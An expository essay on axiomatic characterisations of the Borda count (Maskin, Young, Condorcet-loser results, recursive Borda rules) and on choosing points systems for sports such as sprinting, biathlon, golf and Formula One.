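For general profiles with three candidates, Maskin shows that every Borda tie between x and y is a mixture of four simple ones, apart from moves of z that do not affect the ranking of x and y under the modified condition. Ranking consistency does not cover ties, so he changes each simple profile slightly until all four give the ranking x, y, z, combines them, and lets the changes shrink to zero. Repeating this with y first leaves a tie as the only possibility.

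### A rule that slips through

Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, shows how much depends on ranking consistency. With three candidates, the six rankings form two cycles, one consisting of abc, bca and cab, and the other of their reversals. Gendler's rule multiplies each ballot's Borda points by 2 plus the share of voters whose ballots are in the same cycle.

This rule satisfies Maskin's modified condition because the distances between a and b determine the weights. A ballot comes from the first cycle if a is one place above b or b is two places above a, and from the second cycle otherwise. The rule is also anonymous, neutral, unanimous and positively responsive.

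Gendler's own example of a disagreement with Borda has 31 voters. The following two groups show what goes wrong when electorates combine:

| Ranking | Group 1 | Group 2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| b, c, a | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| b, a, c | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Borda puts b ahead of a by 34 to 33 in group 1, by 27 to 26 in group 2, and by 61 to 59 when the groups vote together. With Gendler's weights, each group separately ranks the candidates a, b, c. In group 1 the weights are 67 to 53 in favour of the first cycle, and a leads b by 2,141 to 2,138. In group 2 they are 59 to 46 in favour of the second, and a leads b by 1,508 to 1,502. When the groups vote together, the two cycles have 23 and 22 voters, the weights are almost equal, and b wins.

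Gendler builds such rules for a continuum of voters and for every finite electorate above a certain size. But if all the ballots come from a single cycle, then for any finite number of voters, anonymity, neutrality and the modified condition leave only Borda, reverse Borda and the rule that always declares a tie.

Maskin left open whether the full theorem holds for finitely many voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, answer that it does. They replace continuity with a condition suited to whole numbers of voters, which requires that a small change in preferences not affect the result too strongly.

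Readers who already accept full reinforcement do not need this machinery. Smith's theorem then implies that the rule is a generalised scoring rule, and the two-ballot argument applies to each of its lists of scores in turn.

### When every head-to-head count is level

Young (1974), in *An axiomatization of Borda's rule*, had reached Borda by a route that involves no independence condition. Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, state the four axioms for methods that rank all the candidates, a version due to Nitzan and Rubinstein (1981); Young's original concerned winners. Two of them, neutrality and consistency (Young's name for reinforcement), are familiar from Smith's theorem. The other two are:

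- Faithfulness: with a single voter, the result is that voter's ranking.
- Cancellation: if, for every pair of candidates, as many voters prefer one as prefer the other, all the candidates tie.

Cancellation is the condition that separates the Borda count from other scoring rules. Together with consistency, it implies that only the head-to-head margins matter. Suppose groups P and Q have the same margin for every pair of candidates, and a group R casts the ballots of P upside down. Every margin is then zero in P and R combined, and also in Q and R combined, so by cancellation each combination ties all the candidates. By consistency, adding a group that ties all the candidates doesn't change the result, so the three groups together must give the same result as P and the same result as Q.

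Four ballots show what this means for points:

| Ballot | Total for each candidate |
|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | a: s₁ + 3s₃ |
| d, c, a, b | b: 3s₂ + s₄ |
| d, b, a, c | c: s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ |
| c, b, a, d | d: 2s₁ + 2s₄ |

Here s₁ to s₄ are the points for first to fourth place. In every pair of candidates, each is ranked above the other on two of the four ballots, so cancellation requires a four-way tie. Setting b's total equal to c's gives 2s₂ = s₁ + s₃, and setting a's equal to c's gives 2s₃ = s₂ + s₄, so the three gaps between consecutive scores are equal.

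With the points 5, 4, 1, 0, which have reversal symmetry, b wins with 12. Under the geometric rule at p = 2, d wins with 14 points because it has two first places. That rule satisfies both independence conditions, which allow any common ratio between gaps. Cancellation fixes the ratio at 1 and involves only one list.

Borda satisfies cancellation because a candidate's total is the number of rivals ranked below it, added up over all ballots. This makes Borda the only scoring rule whose totals can be computed from a table of head-to-head results. The whole dispute is again whether d's two first places and two last places should score more or less than b's three second places and one last place, and under cancellation they must score the same.

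### Candidates who lose every comparison

A Condorcet loser is a candidate who loses to every rival in a head-to-head majority vote. Every majority loser is a Condorcet loser, but a Condorcet loser need not be last on many ballots. Borda never elects a Condorcet loser, and Fishburn and Gehrlein (1976) proved that every other scoring rule does so on some profile. The geometric rules that never elect a majority loser are therefore those with p up to 1, but only Borda (p = 1) also never elects a Condorcet loser.

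An example with nine voters shows the failure at p = 1/2, where the points are 3, 2 and 0. Four voters rank the candidates y, x, z, four rank them z, x, y, and one ranks them y, z, x. Candidate x wins with 16 points to 15 for y and 14 for z, although x loses to each of them head-to-head by 5 votes to 4.

How often does this happen? Doi and Nakamura (2026), in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, reproduce figures by Lepelley, Pierron and Valognes (2000) for three candidates and 101 voters. They give the probability of electing a Condorcet loser when there is one. Converted from the points for second place into p, they are:

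| p above 1 | Probability | p below 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.1% |
| 2.33 | 0.5% | 0.43 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 0.25 | 1.4% |
| 9 | 2.4% | 0.11 | 2.5% |
| Plurality | 4.7% | Antiplurality | 4.5% |

At p = 1 the probability is zero. The figures depend on assumptions about how voters' rankings arise, but their pattern is clear enough that one might expect a rule nearer to Borda to be safer in every case.

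Doi and Nakamura say that one scoring rule dominates another if it elects a Condorcet loser on a strict subset of the profiles where the other does. They prove that Borda dominates every other scoring rule and is the only one that dominates any. For every scoring rule except Borda, however close to it, and any second rule, there is a profile on which the first elects a Condorcet loser and the second does not.

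Here is a case with 47 voters:

| Number of ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 10 | x, y, z |
| 3 | x, z, y |
| 10 | y, x, z |
| 10 | z, x, y |
| 14 | z, y, x |

Candidate x loses to each rival by 24 to 23, so it is the Condorcet loser. At p = 1/2, x still wins, with 79 points to 78 each for y and z. At p = 1/10, which is much further from Borda, first, second and third places earn 11, 10 and 0 points, and y beats x by 350 to 343. Candidate x wins only when p is between 1/3 and 6/11.

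Doi and Nakamura first build such profiles for three candidates and then add candidates one at a time. To go from three to four, they put a new candidate w last on every ballot of a suitable three-candidate profile. They then add three groups of ballots of the same size, in which the original candidates are balanced and w comes third, second and first respectively. These groups don't change the point differences among the original three, and they leave w with an average score and a head-to-head tie with x. One extra ballot, ranking the candidates w, z, y, x, makes x lose to w as well. If the top three entries of a list are Borda's, Doi and Nakamura use other parts of the list, with a separate construction for one exceptional case.

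An organiser who chooses p = 1.1 as a near-Borda compromise therefore runs a small risk of this failure, and when it happens, a cruder rule might have avoided it.

### Using Borda more than once

Borda never elects a Condorcet loser, but it can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. In Maskin's example with 100 voters, y beats both x and z by 55 to 45, but Borda elects x. Goto and Nakada's recursive Borda rules eliminate the candidates with the lowest Borda totals, and possibly others, then repeat the count without them. In Maskin's example, they eliminate z, and y beats x in the second round.

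They prove that a recursive Borda rule always elects the Condorcet winner, when there is one, if and only if it never removes a candidate whose total is above average. A Condorcet winner wins more than half of the comparisons against every rival, so its total is above average in every round. Conversely, for any candidate with an above-average total, some profile with the same totals up to scale makes that candidate a Condorcet winner, so a rule that removes it would eliminate the Condorcet winner in that profile. Baldwin's rule, which removes only the lowest candidate, and Nanson's, which removes everyone at or below the average, are the two extremes of the class that meets this condition.

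Recursive Borda rules give up reinforcement. Suppose twelve voters split evenly among the rankings bac, cba and acb. Every recursive Borda rule ties all three candidates. Six more voters, three with abc, two with bca and one with cab, give a and b 7 points each and c only 4, so c is eliminated and a beats b by 4 to 2. When all eighteen vote together, c is again eliminated, but b now beats a by 10 to 8. Goto and Nakada use this example to prove that no recursive Borda rule satisfies Young's consistency. They replace it with a weaker version that concerns only who is eliminated in the current round.

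### Different reasons for equal gaps

Only the theorem of Kondratev and colleagues relies on what happens when a candidate leaves. Reversal symmetry compares places with their mirror images, so determining the gaps in between requires a condition that links elections with different numbers of candidates. Maskin's condition is related to Arrow's independence condition, but it compares profiles over the same candidates. Cancellation and the ban on electing Condorcet losers are not independence conditions. These three conditions fix equal gaps for each number of candidates separately, and equal gaps imply independence of unanimous winners and losers.

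The theorems also support Borda for different reasons. Maskin favors it because it uses information that a head-to-head count between two candidates ignores. Young's cancellation axiom instead discards everything except head-to-head counts. The Kemeny rule satisfies cancellation but violates Maskin's condition, so a follower of Condorcet could accept Young's axiom and find Maskin's argument irrelevant.

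The four theorems provide less independent evidence for the Borda count than their number suggests, because someone who objects to equal gaps between scores has reason to resist all of them. Someone who thinks a win should count for more than avoiding last place will reject reversal symmetry, which treats the two alike. They will also reject Maskin's condition, which gives a step at the top of the ballot the same value as a step at the bottom, and cancellation, which lets two last places offset two wins. They may also consider a Condorcet loser with many wins a good champion. A fifth theorem with a different premise would be unlikely to persuade them.

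## Choosing the parameter for a real competition

The axioms on majority winners, reversal symmetry and majority losers each fix p, but few sports federations want the medal count, the Borda count or the threshold rule. An organiser who accepts the two independence conditions therefore usually still has to choose p. Kondratev and colleagues also calculate the best points for each place from measured performances, without considering removals, and then find the geometric rule closest to the result.

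### What an organiser wants to reward

Suppose each athlete has a result x in every event, such as a distance or a time, recorded so that a higher number is better. To compare athletes over a season, the organiser needs a function that combines all of an athlete's results into one measure of quality. Kondratev and colleagues impose four conditions on this function:

- Common zero: adding the same constant to every result of both athletes doesn't change which of them is better. A javelin throw of 95 metres can go down as 95 or as 3.48 metres short of the world record.
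- Unanimity: an athlete who does better in every event has higher quality.
- Separability: events in which two athletes have identical results don't affect which of them is better.
- Anonymity: the order of an athlete's results doesn't matter.

By a theorem in Hervé Moulin's 1991 book, the continuous functions that meet all four conditions depend on a single positive number, λ. Quality is the sum of λ^x over all events if λ is above 1, the sum of the results x if λ is 1, and minus the sum of λ^x if λ is below 1. Powers satisfy the common-zero condition because adding c to every result multiplies every λ^x by λ^c, which leaves all comparisons unchanged.

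The choice of λ reflects an attitude to risk. Suppose two javelin throwers, a and b, have identical last three throws, but in the first three a throws 94, 90 and 89 metres and b throws 93, 93 and 92. At λ = 1 the organiser compares averages and prefers b. The organiser prefers a only when λ is above about 2.3, so that each extra metre more than doubles the value of a throw.

A λ below 1 suits an organiser who mainly wants competitors to avoid bad results. Kondratev and colleagues mention the Castrol Toyota Racing Series, which trains young drivers. In 2018 it had 14 drivers and gave 24 points even for fourteenth place. Robert Shwartzman won with 916 points to Richard Verschoor's 911. Verschoor failed to finish one race and would have won the title by finishing it in any position.

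### From performances to points

Adding up λ^x directly would be simpler than awarding points, but raw results are hard to compare between events because wind, rain and heat change the times. A single failure to finish could also outweigh several wins.

Points can approximate the same total. If the organiser knows only that an athlete came third, the best estimate of that performance's value is the average of λ^x among athletes who come third. The best points for each place are therefore the average value of the performances that finish there, and an athlete's points over the season add up to their expected quality. Kondratev and colleagues take this theorem from two earlier papers, by Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer and by Boutilier and colleagues.

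The theorem assumes that the races are independent and that all athletes are equally strong beforehand. The second assumption is false in most sports, as Kondratev and colleagues acknowledge.

The worked example uses the men's 100 metres in six races of the 2015 Diamond League. The winners finished 0.16, 0.30, 0.17, 0.54, 0.23 and 0.29 seconds outside the world record of 9.58 seconds, an average of 0.28. Repeating this for each place and rescaling the averages to run from 100 to 0 gives the points for λ = 1. For λ = 100, each finishing time is first converted into a power of 100.

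| Place | Average seconds behind the record | Points at λ = 1 | Points at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 73 | 51 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 59 | 34 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 49 | 26 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 42 | 20 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 27 | 11 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 11 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |

A λ of 100 is less extreme than it sounds because a second is a very large margin in this event. A run that is a tenth of a second faster is worth about 1.6 times as much.

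Six races are a small sample. Over 37 men's finals from 2015 to 2019, the average times behind the record for first to eighth place were 0.36, 0.41, 0.45, 0.49, 0.54, 0.58, 0.62 and 0.74 seconds. The same calculation gives about 100, 87, 76, 66, 53, 42, 32 and 0 points at λ = 1. Second place is worth 87 points instead of 73, so an organiser who relied on the first season would have greatly overvalued winning relative to second place.

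### Biathlon, golf and sprints

Kondratev and colleagues compared these optimal points with the points that three sports used, and looked for the nearest geometric rule. They rescaled both lists to run from 1 to 0 and chose the p that minimised the squared error in the difference between two places, weighting every pair of places equally.

| Competition | Data | Best match for official points | Geometric comparison |
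|---|---|---|---|
| Biathlon, women's 7.5 km sprint | 15 races, 2018–2020 | λ = 1 | p = 1.058 for points, 1.244 for prize money |
| PGA Tour golf, Category 500 | 55 tournaments, 2017–2019 | λ = 1.4 | p = 1.465, a poor fit |
| Diamond League, women's 200 m | 28 finals, 2015–2019 | λ = 1 | p = 1.08 |
| Diamond League, men's 100 m | 37 finals, 2015–2019 | λ = 1 | p = 1.024 |

In biathlon, the geometric rule fits the prize money much better than it fits the points. The first seven prizes were 15,000, 12,000, 9,000, 7,000, 6,000, 5,000 and 4,000 euros. Starting from 15,000 and dividing by 1.244 each time gives about 12,060, 9,690, 7,790, 6,260, 5,030 and 4,050. For the points, the geometric scores are too high near the top and too low further down. If a win earns 60 points, p = 1.058 gives 53 for third place and 16 for twentieth, whereas the official points were 48 and 21.

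The geometric fit fails in golf. The next table shows points as a percentage of the winner's.

| Place | Official points | Optimal, λ = 1.4 | Geometric, p = 1.465 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.8 | 55.9 | 68.3 |
| 3 | 37.6 | 42.7 | 46.6 |
| 5 | 21.5 | 25.9 | 21.7 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 12.7 | 3.2 |

At λ = 1.4, a tournament score one stroke lower is worth 1.4 times as much on average. Kondratev and colleagues doubt that an organiser would arrive at these points without a similar idea in mind. The match is striking for a rule with one adjustable number, but it doesn't show how the organisers chose the points. The PGA Tour's points are also almost identical to its prize money, so the two matches are probably not independent evidence.

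In 1990, Ronald Ehrenberg and Michael Bognanno found that golfers who are far behind after three rounds tend to play badly in the fourth, and attributed this to the much larger gaps between the top prizes. Kondratev and colleagues argue that unequal prize gaps alone are not enough to explain it. In the model, when λ = 1, saving one more stroke adds the same expected reward at any score, even if the prize gaps are very unequal. When λ = 1.4, it adds more to a good score than to a bad one, so trailing golfers have less reason to try.

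Second, erratic golfers earn more than steady ones with slightly better averages. A golfer with two average tournaments has a quality of 1 + 1 = 2. A golfer who is two strokes better than average in one tournament and two strokes worse in the other has a quality of 1.96 + 0.51 = 2.47, almost a quarter more.

### Why an even spread gives geometric points

If performances are spread evenly over a range, the average gaps between neighbouring finishers are equal. At λ = 1 the optimal points then also have equal gaps, so they are the Borda count. For other values of λ, suppose that each finisher is exactly d behind the one in front. Each power λ^x is then λ^d times the next one down, so the points are geometric with p = λ^d when λ is above 1. (When λ is below 1, the minus sign turns the order round, but the ratio between gaps is still λ^d.)

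Elite sprinting comes close to this. All the finalists run near the limit of human ability, so their times fall in a narrow range, and any smooth distribution is nearly even over a narrow enough range. In the 37 men's finals, consecutive finishers from first to seventh place are 0.04 or 0.05 seconds apart on average. Kondratev and colleagues left eighth place out of their fits because the gap to it is two to three times larger, which they attribute to runners easing off when they are beaten.

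For an organiser with λ = 100, an average gap of 0.043 seconds gives a predicted p of 100^0.043, or about 1.22, while the fitted value is 1.329. The prediction is only rough, probably because an exceptionally fast winning time raises an average of powers more than it raises an average of times. The geometric curve at the fitted p still follows the optimal points closely.

The average gaps between golf scores are large at the top and bottom of the field and small in the middle. No value of p can reproduce this pattern. Kondratev and colleagues suggest that the data may mix two leagues of different strength.

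### Titles decided early and titles without a win

A federation may care more about keeping spectators interested than about measuring quality. It may want to avoid a champion without a race win, like Emilio Alzamora in 1999. The opposite problem is a title decided too early, as in Formula One in 2002, when Michael Schumacher became champion after 11 of the 17 races. According to *Tournament design* (2024), a review of research on sports rules, interest in Formula One falls once the champion is known. Csató cites an estimate that it falls by about a third.

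Csató used simulated seasons to measure both risks for four historical Formula One systems and four geometric ones. None of the eight systems gave points below tenth place. The last column below comes from the earlier formula for the share of wins that guarantees a title, not from the simulation, and assumes that a driver can also score nothing.

| System | Points | Title certain with more than |
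|---|---|---|
| 1961–1990 | 9, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 75% of wins |
| 1991–2002 | 10, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 71% |
| 2003–2009 | 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 83% |
| Since 2010 | 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 1 | 78% |
| p = 1 | 10, 9, 8, ..., 1 | 91% |
| p = 1.05 | 12.58, 11.03, 9.55, ..., 1 | 89% |
| p = 1.3 | 42.62, 32.01, 23.86, ..., 1 | 80% |
| p = 1.6 | 181.59, 112.87, 69.92, ..., 1 | 73% |

The simulation used real race results from the 2007 to 2019 seasons. One dataset contained all the seasons from 2010 on, and the other contained the six seasons with a close finish (2007 to 2010, 2012 and 2016). Csató identified each driver by final position in the championship, so each race became a list of where the eventual champion, the runner-up and the others finished.

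One method of simulating a race picked a real race at random. The other picked two real races, tossed a coin for each driver to decide which result to use, and turned the mixture into a proper ranking. The second method can give second place to a driver who came first in one race and third in the other. The two methods gave practically the same results.

Champions without a win were very rare in these seasons, so Csató simulated a cautious champion. Whenever the driver who would be champion under the current points won a race, the simulation swapped that driver with the runner-up in that race. It then scored the altered season under all eight systems, and repeated the process 100,000 times for each setting.

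Scoring systems that lowered the risk of a champion without a win generally raised the risk of the title being decided early. A champion without a win was about twice as likely when a win earned 9 points as when it earned 10, with all other points the same. The 2003 system reduced the number of races left after the title was decided, but made winning much less important. Csató calls it an overreaction to seasons like 2002. Under the 2003 points, Schumacher would still have won the 2002 title after 12 races, only one race later than he did.

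The system in use since 2010 is about halfway between those of 1961 and 2003 in its risk of a champion without a win. Csató finds it close to the efficient frontier, where a system can reduce this risk only by increasing the risk of an early title, and vice versa. This is clearest for seasons with a close finish, in which it beats the 2003 system. The geometric rules do no better than the historical systems. The rule with p = 1.6 behaves like the systems of 1961 and 1991, and p = 1.3 is a reasonable alternative to those of 2003 and 2010 for early titles. Some titles are decided early however flat the points are, and lowering p from 1.05 to 1 barely delays the decision but makes a champion without a win more likely.

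In longer seasons, more races remain after the title is decided, roughly in proportion to the season's length. Champions without a win also become rarer, except perhaps under the two flattest geometric rules.

Csató considers the comparisons between systems more reliable than the exact probabilities. The study's main omission is strategy. Simulated drivers race the same way however many points a win is worth, so the study cannot test Bernie Ecclestone's argument about overtaking. The cautious champion covers only one extreme case of strategic driving, and it becomes less realistic in a long season, since even a driver who takes no risks will probably win a race by luck. The study can therefore rule out clearly bad systems but gives little basis for choosing between similar ones.

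*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) uses a different test, which requires no view about risk or excitement. It splits each season's races into two groups, ranks the drivers separately on each group, and favours the rule whose two rankings agree most. A rule can be consistent in this way without rewarding the right things. On 27 years of Formula One results, the recent official systems did better than Borda, and a list of points optimised for this test did slightly better still. The comparison is slightly uneven because the paper tested each official system only on the years when Formula One used it, but tested the other rules on all 27 years.

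### The tables in force

The FIA (2026) regulations for the current Formula One season keep the 2010 points list for full-length races. The gaps between successive places are 7, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and zero from eleventh place down.

Fitting the first eleven places with the method used for biathlon and golf gives p of about 1.19. A geometric rule with this p and 25 points for a win would give 20.2, 16.1, 12.7, 9.8, 7.4, 5.3, 3.6, 2.2 and 1.0 points to the next nine places. The official list differs by about two points for second place and by about one point or less for the other places.

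Even so, the difference can reverse the order of two competitors. Suppose w wins two races in which a comes second and sixth, and b comes third and fourth. Then b leads a by 27 to 26. If the stewards remove w from both results, a leads b by 35 to 33. Under a geometric rule for the whole field, a would be ahead when p is above about 1.32 and behind when it is below, with or without w.

Sprints, which are shorter races held on some weekends, award 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to the top eight drivers. This is exactly Borda down to ninth place, but the grid can have up to 24 cars, and every driver from ninth down scores zero.

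Biathlon's scoring has moved further from geometric points since Kondratev and colleagues studied it. The IBU raised the value of a win from 60 to 90 points so that athletes who missed a race through illness could still win the overall title, according to its *Rule changes for 2022/2023*. The same changes made every race count towards that title, whereas athletes could previously drop some results. After talks with its Athletes' Committee, the IBU raised the points for third to ninth place for 2024/25.

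The 2025/26 list starts 90, 75, 65, 55, 50, 45, 41, 37, 34, 31, according to *2025–26 Biathlon World Cup*. The gaps down to tenth place are 15, 10, 10, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3, and the average ratio between neighbouring gaps is about 1.22. From tenth place down, the list is Borda, so no single p fits both parts.

Mass starts have 30 athletes and use the same points list down to twenty-first place, but after that the gaps between places are 2 points instead of 1. So the two lists don't match in the way that independence of unanimous losers requires.

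The prize money is again closer to geometric. The first three athletes in a 2025/26 race earned 20,000, 16,000 and 13,000 euros, according to the IBU, so each prize was about four fifths of the one before. For the same season, the IBU abolished tie-breaking for the overall title, which removes the reversals that the tie-break on number of wins could cause.

### Accuracy or protection

In general, the points that best estimate performance are not geometric, and unless they are, removing a unanimous winner or loser can change the order of the other competitors.

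An organiser who prefers accuracy gives up the guarantee that removing a winner leaves the order of the other runners unchanged, as the 100 metres points from 2015 show. The list 100, 73, 59, 49, 42, 27, 11, 0 has gaps of 27, 14, 10, 7, 15, 16 and 11. If a comes second and sixth while b comes third and fourth, b leads by 108 to 100. If the winner of both races is then removed and the 0 is dropped from the list, a leads by 142 to 132. Recomputing the optimal points for seven runners would not generally solve this, because the new gaps need not be proportional to the old ones. The organiser also needs reliable past results for every place, and has to defend a list that changes with the data.

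The amount of accuracy an organiser gives up for protection depends on the sport. In sprinting it is close to zero. In golf, the best geometric rule would cut tenth place from 14.5% of the winner's points to 3.2%. That seems a lot to give up for protection that would rarely apply, since no golfer is likely to win every tournament of a season. The protection also doesn't cover cases like Ekaterina Glazyrina's, in which the disqualified athlete finished between two rivals in one of the races.

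Biathlon has a better reason to adopt a geometric rule. Its event titles can depend on as few as two races, and Gabriela Soukalová won both races of one such event. The IBU could estimate how far apart the athletes usually finish, decide how much a faster time should be worth, and use the p that fits best for the whole points list. It would mainly lose the freedom to adjust the points for individual places, which it has used twice since 2022.
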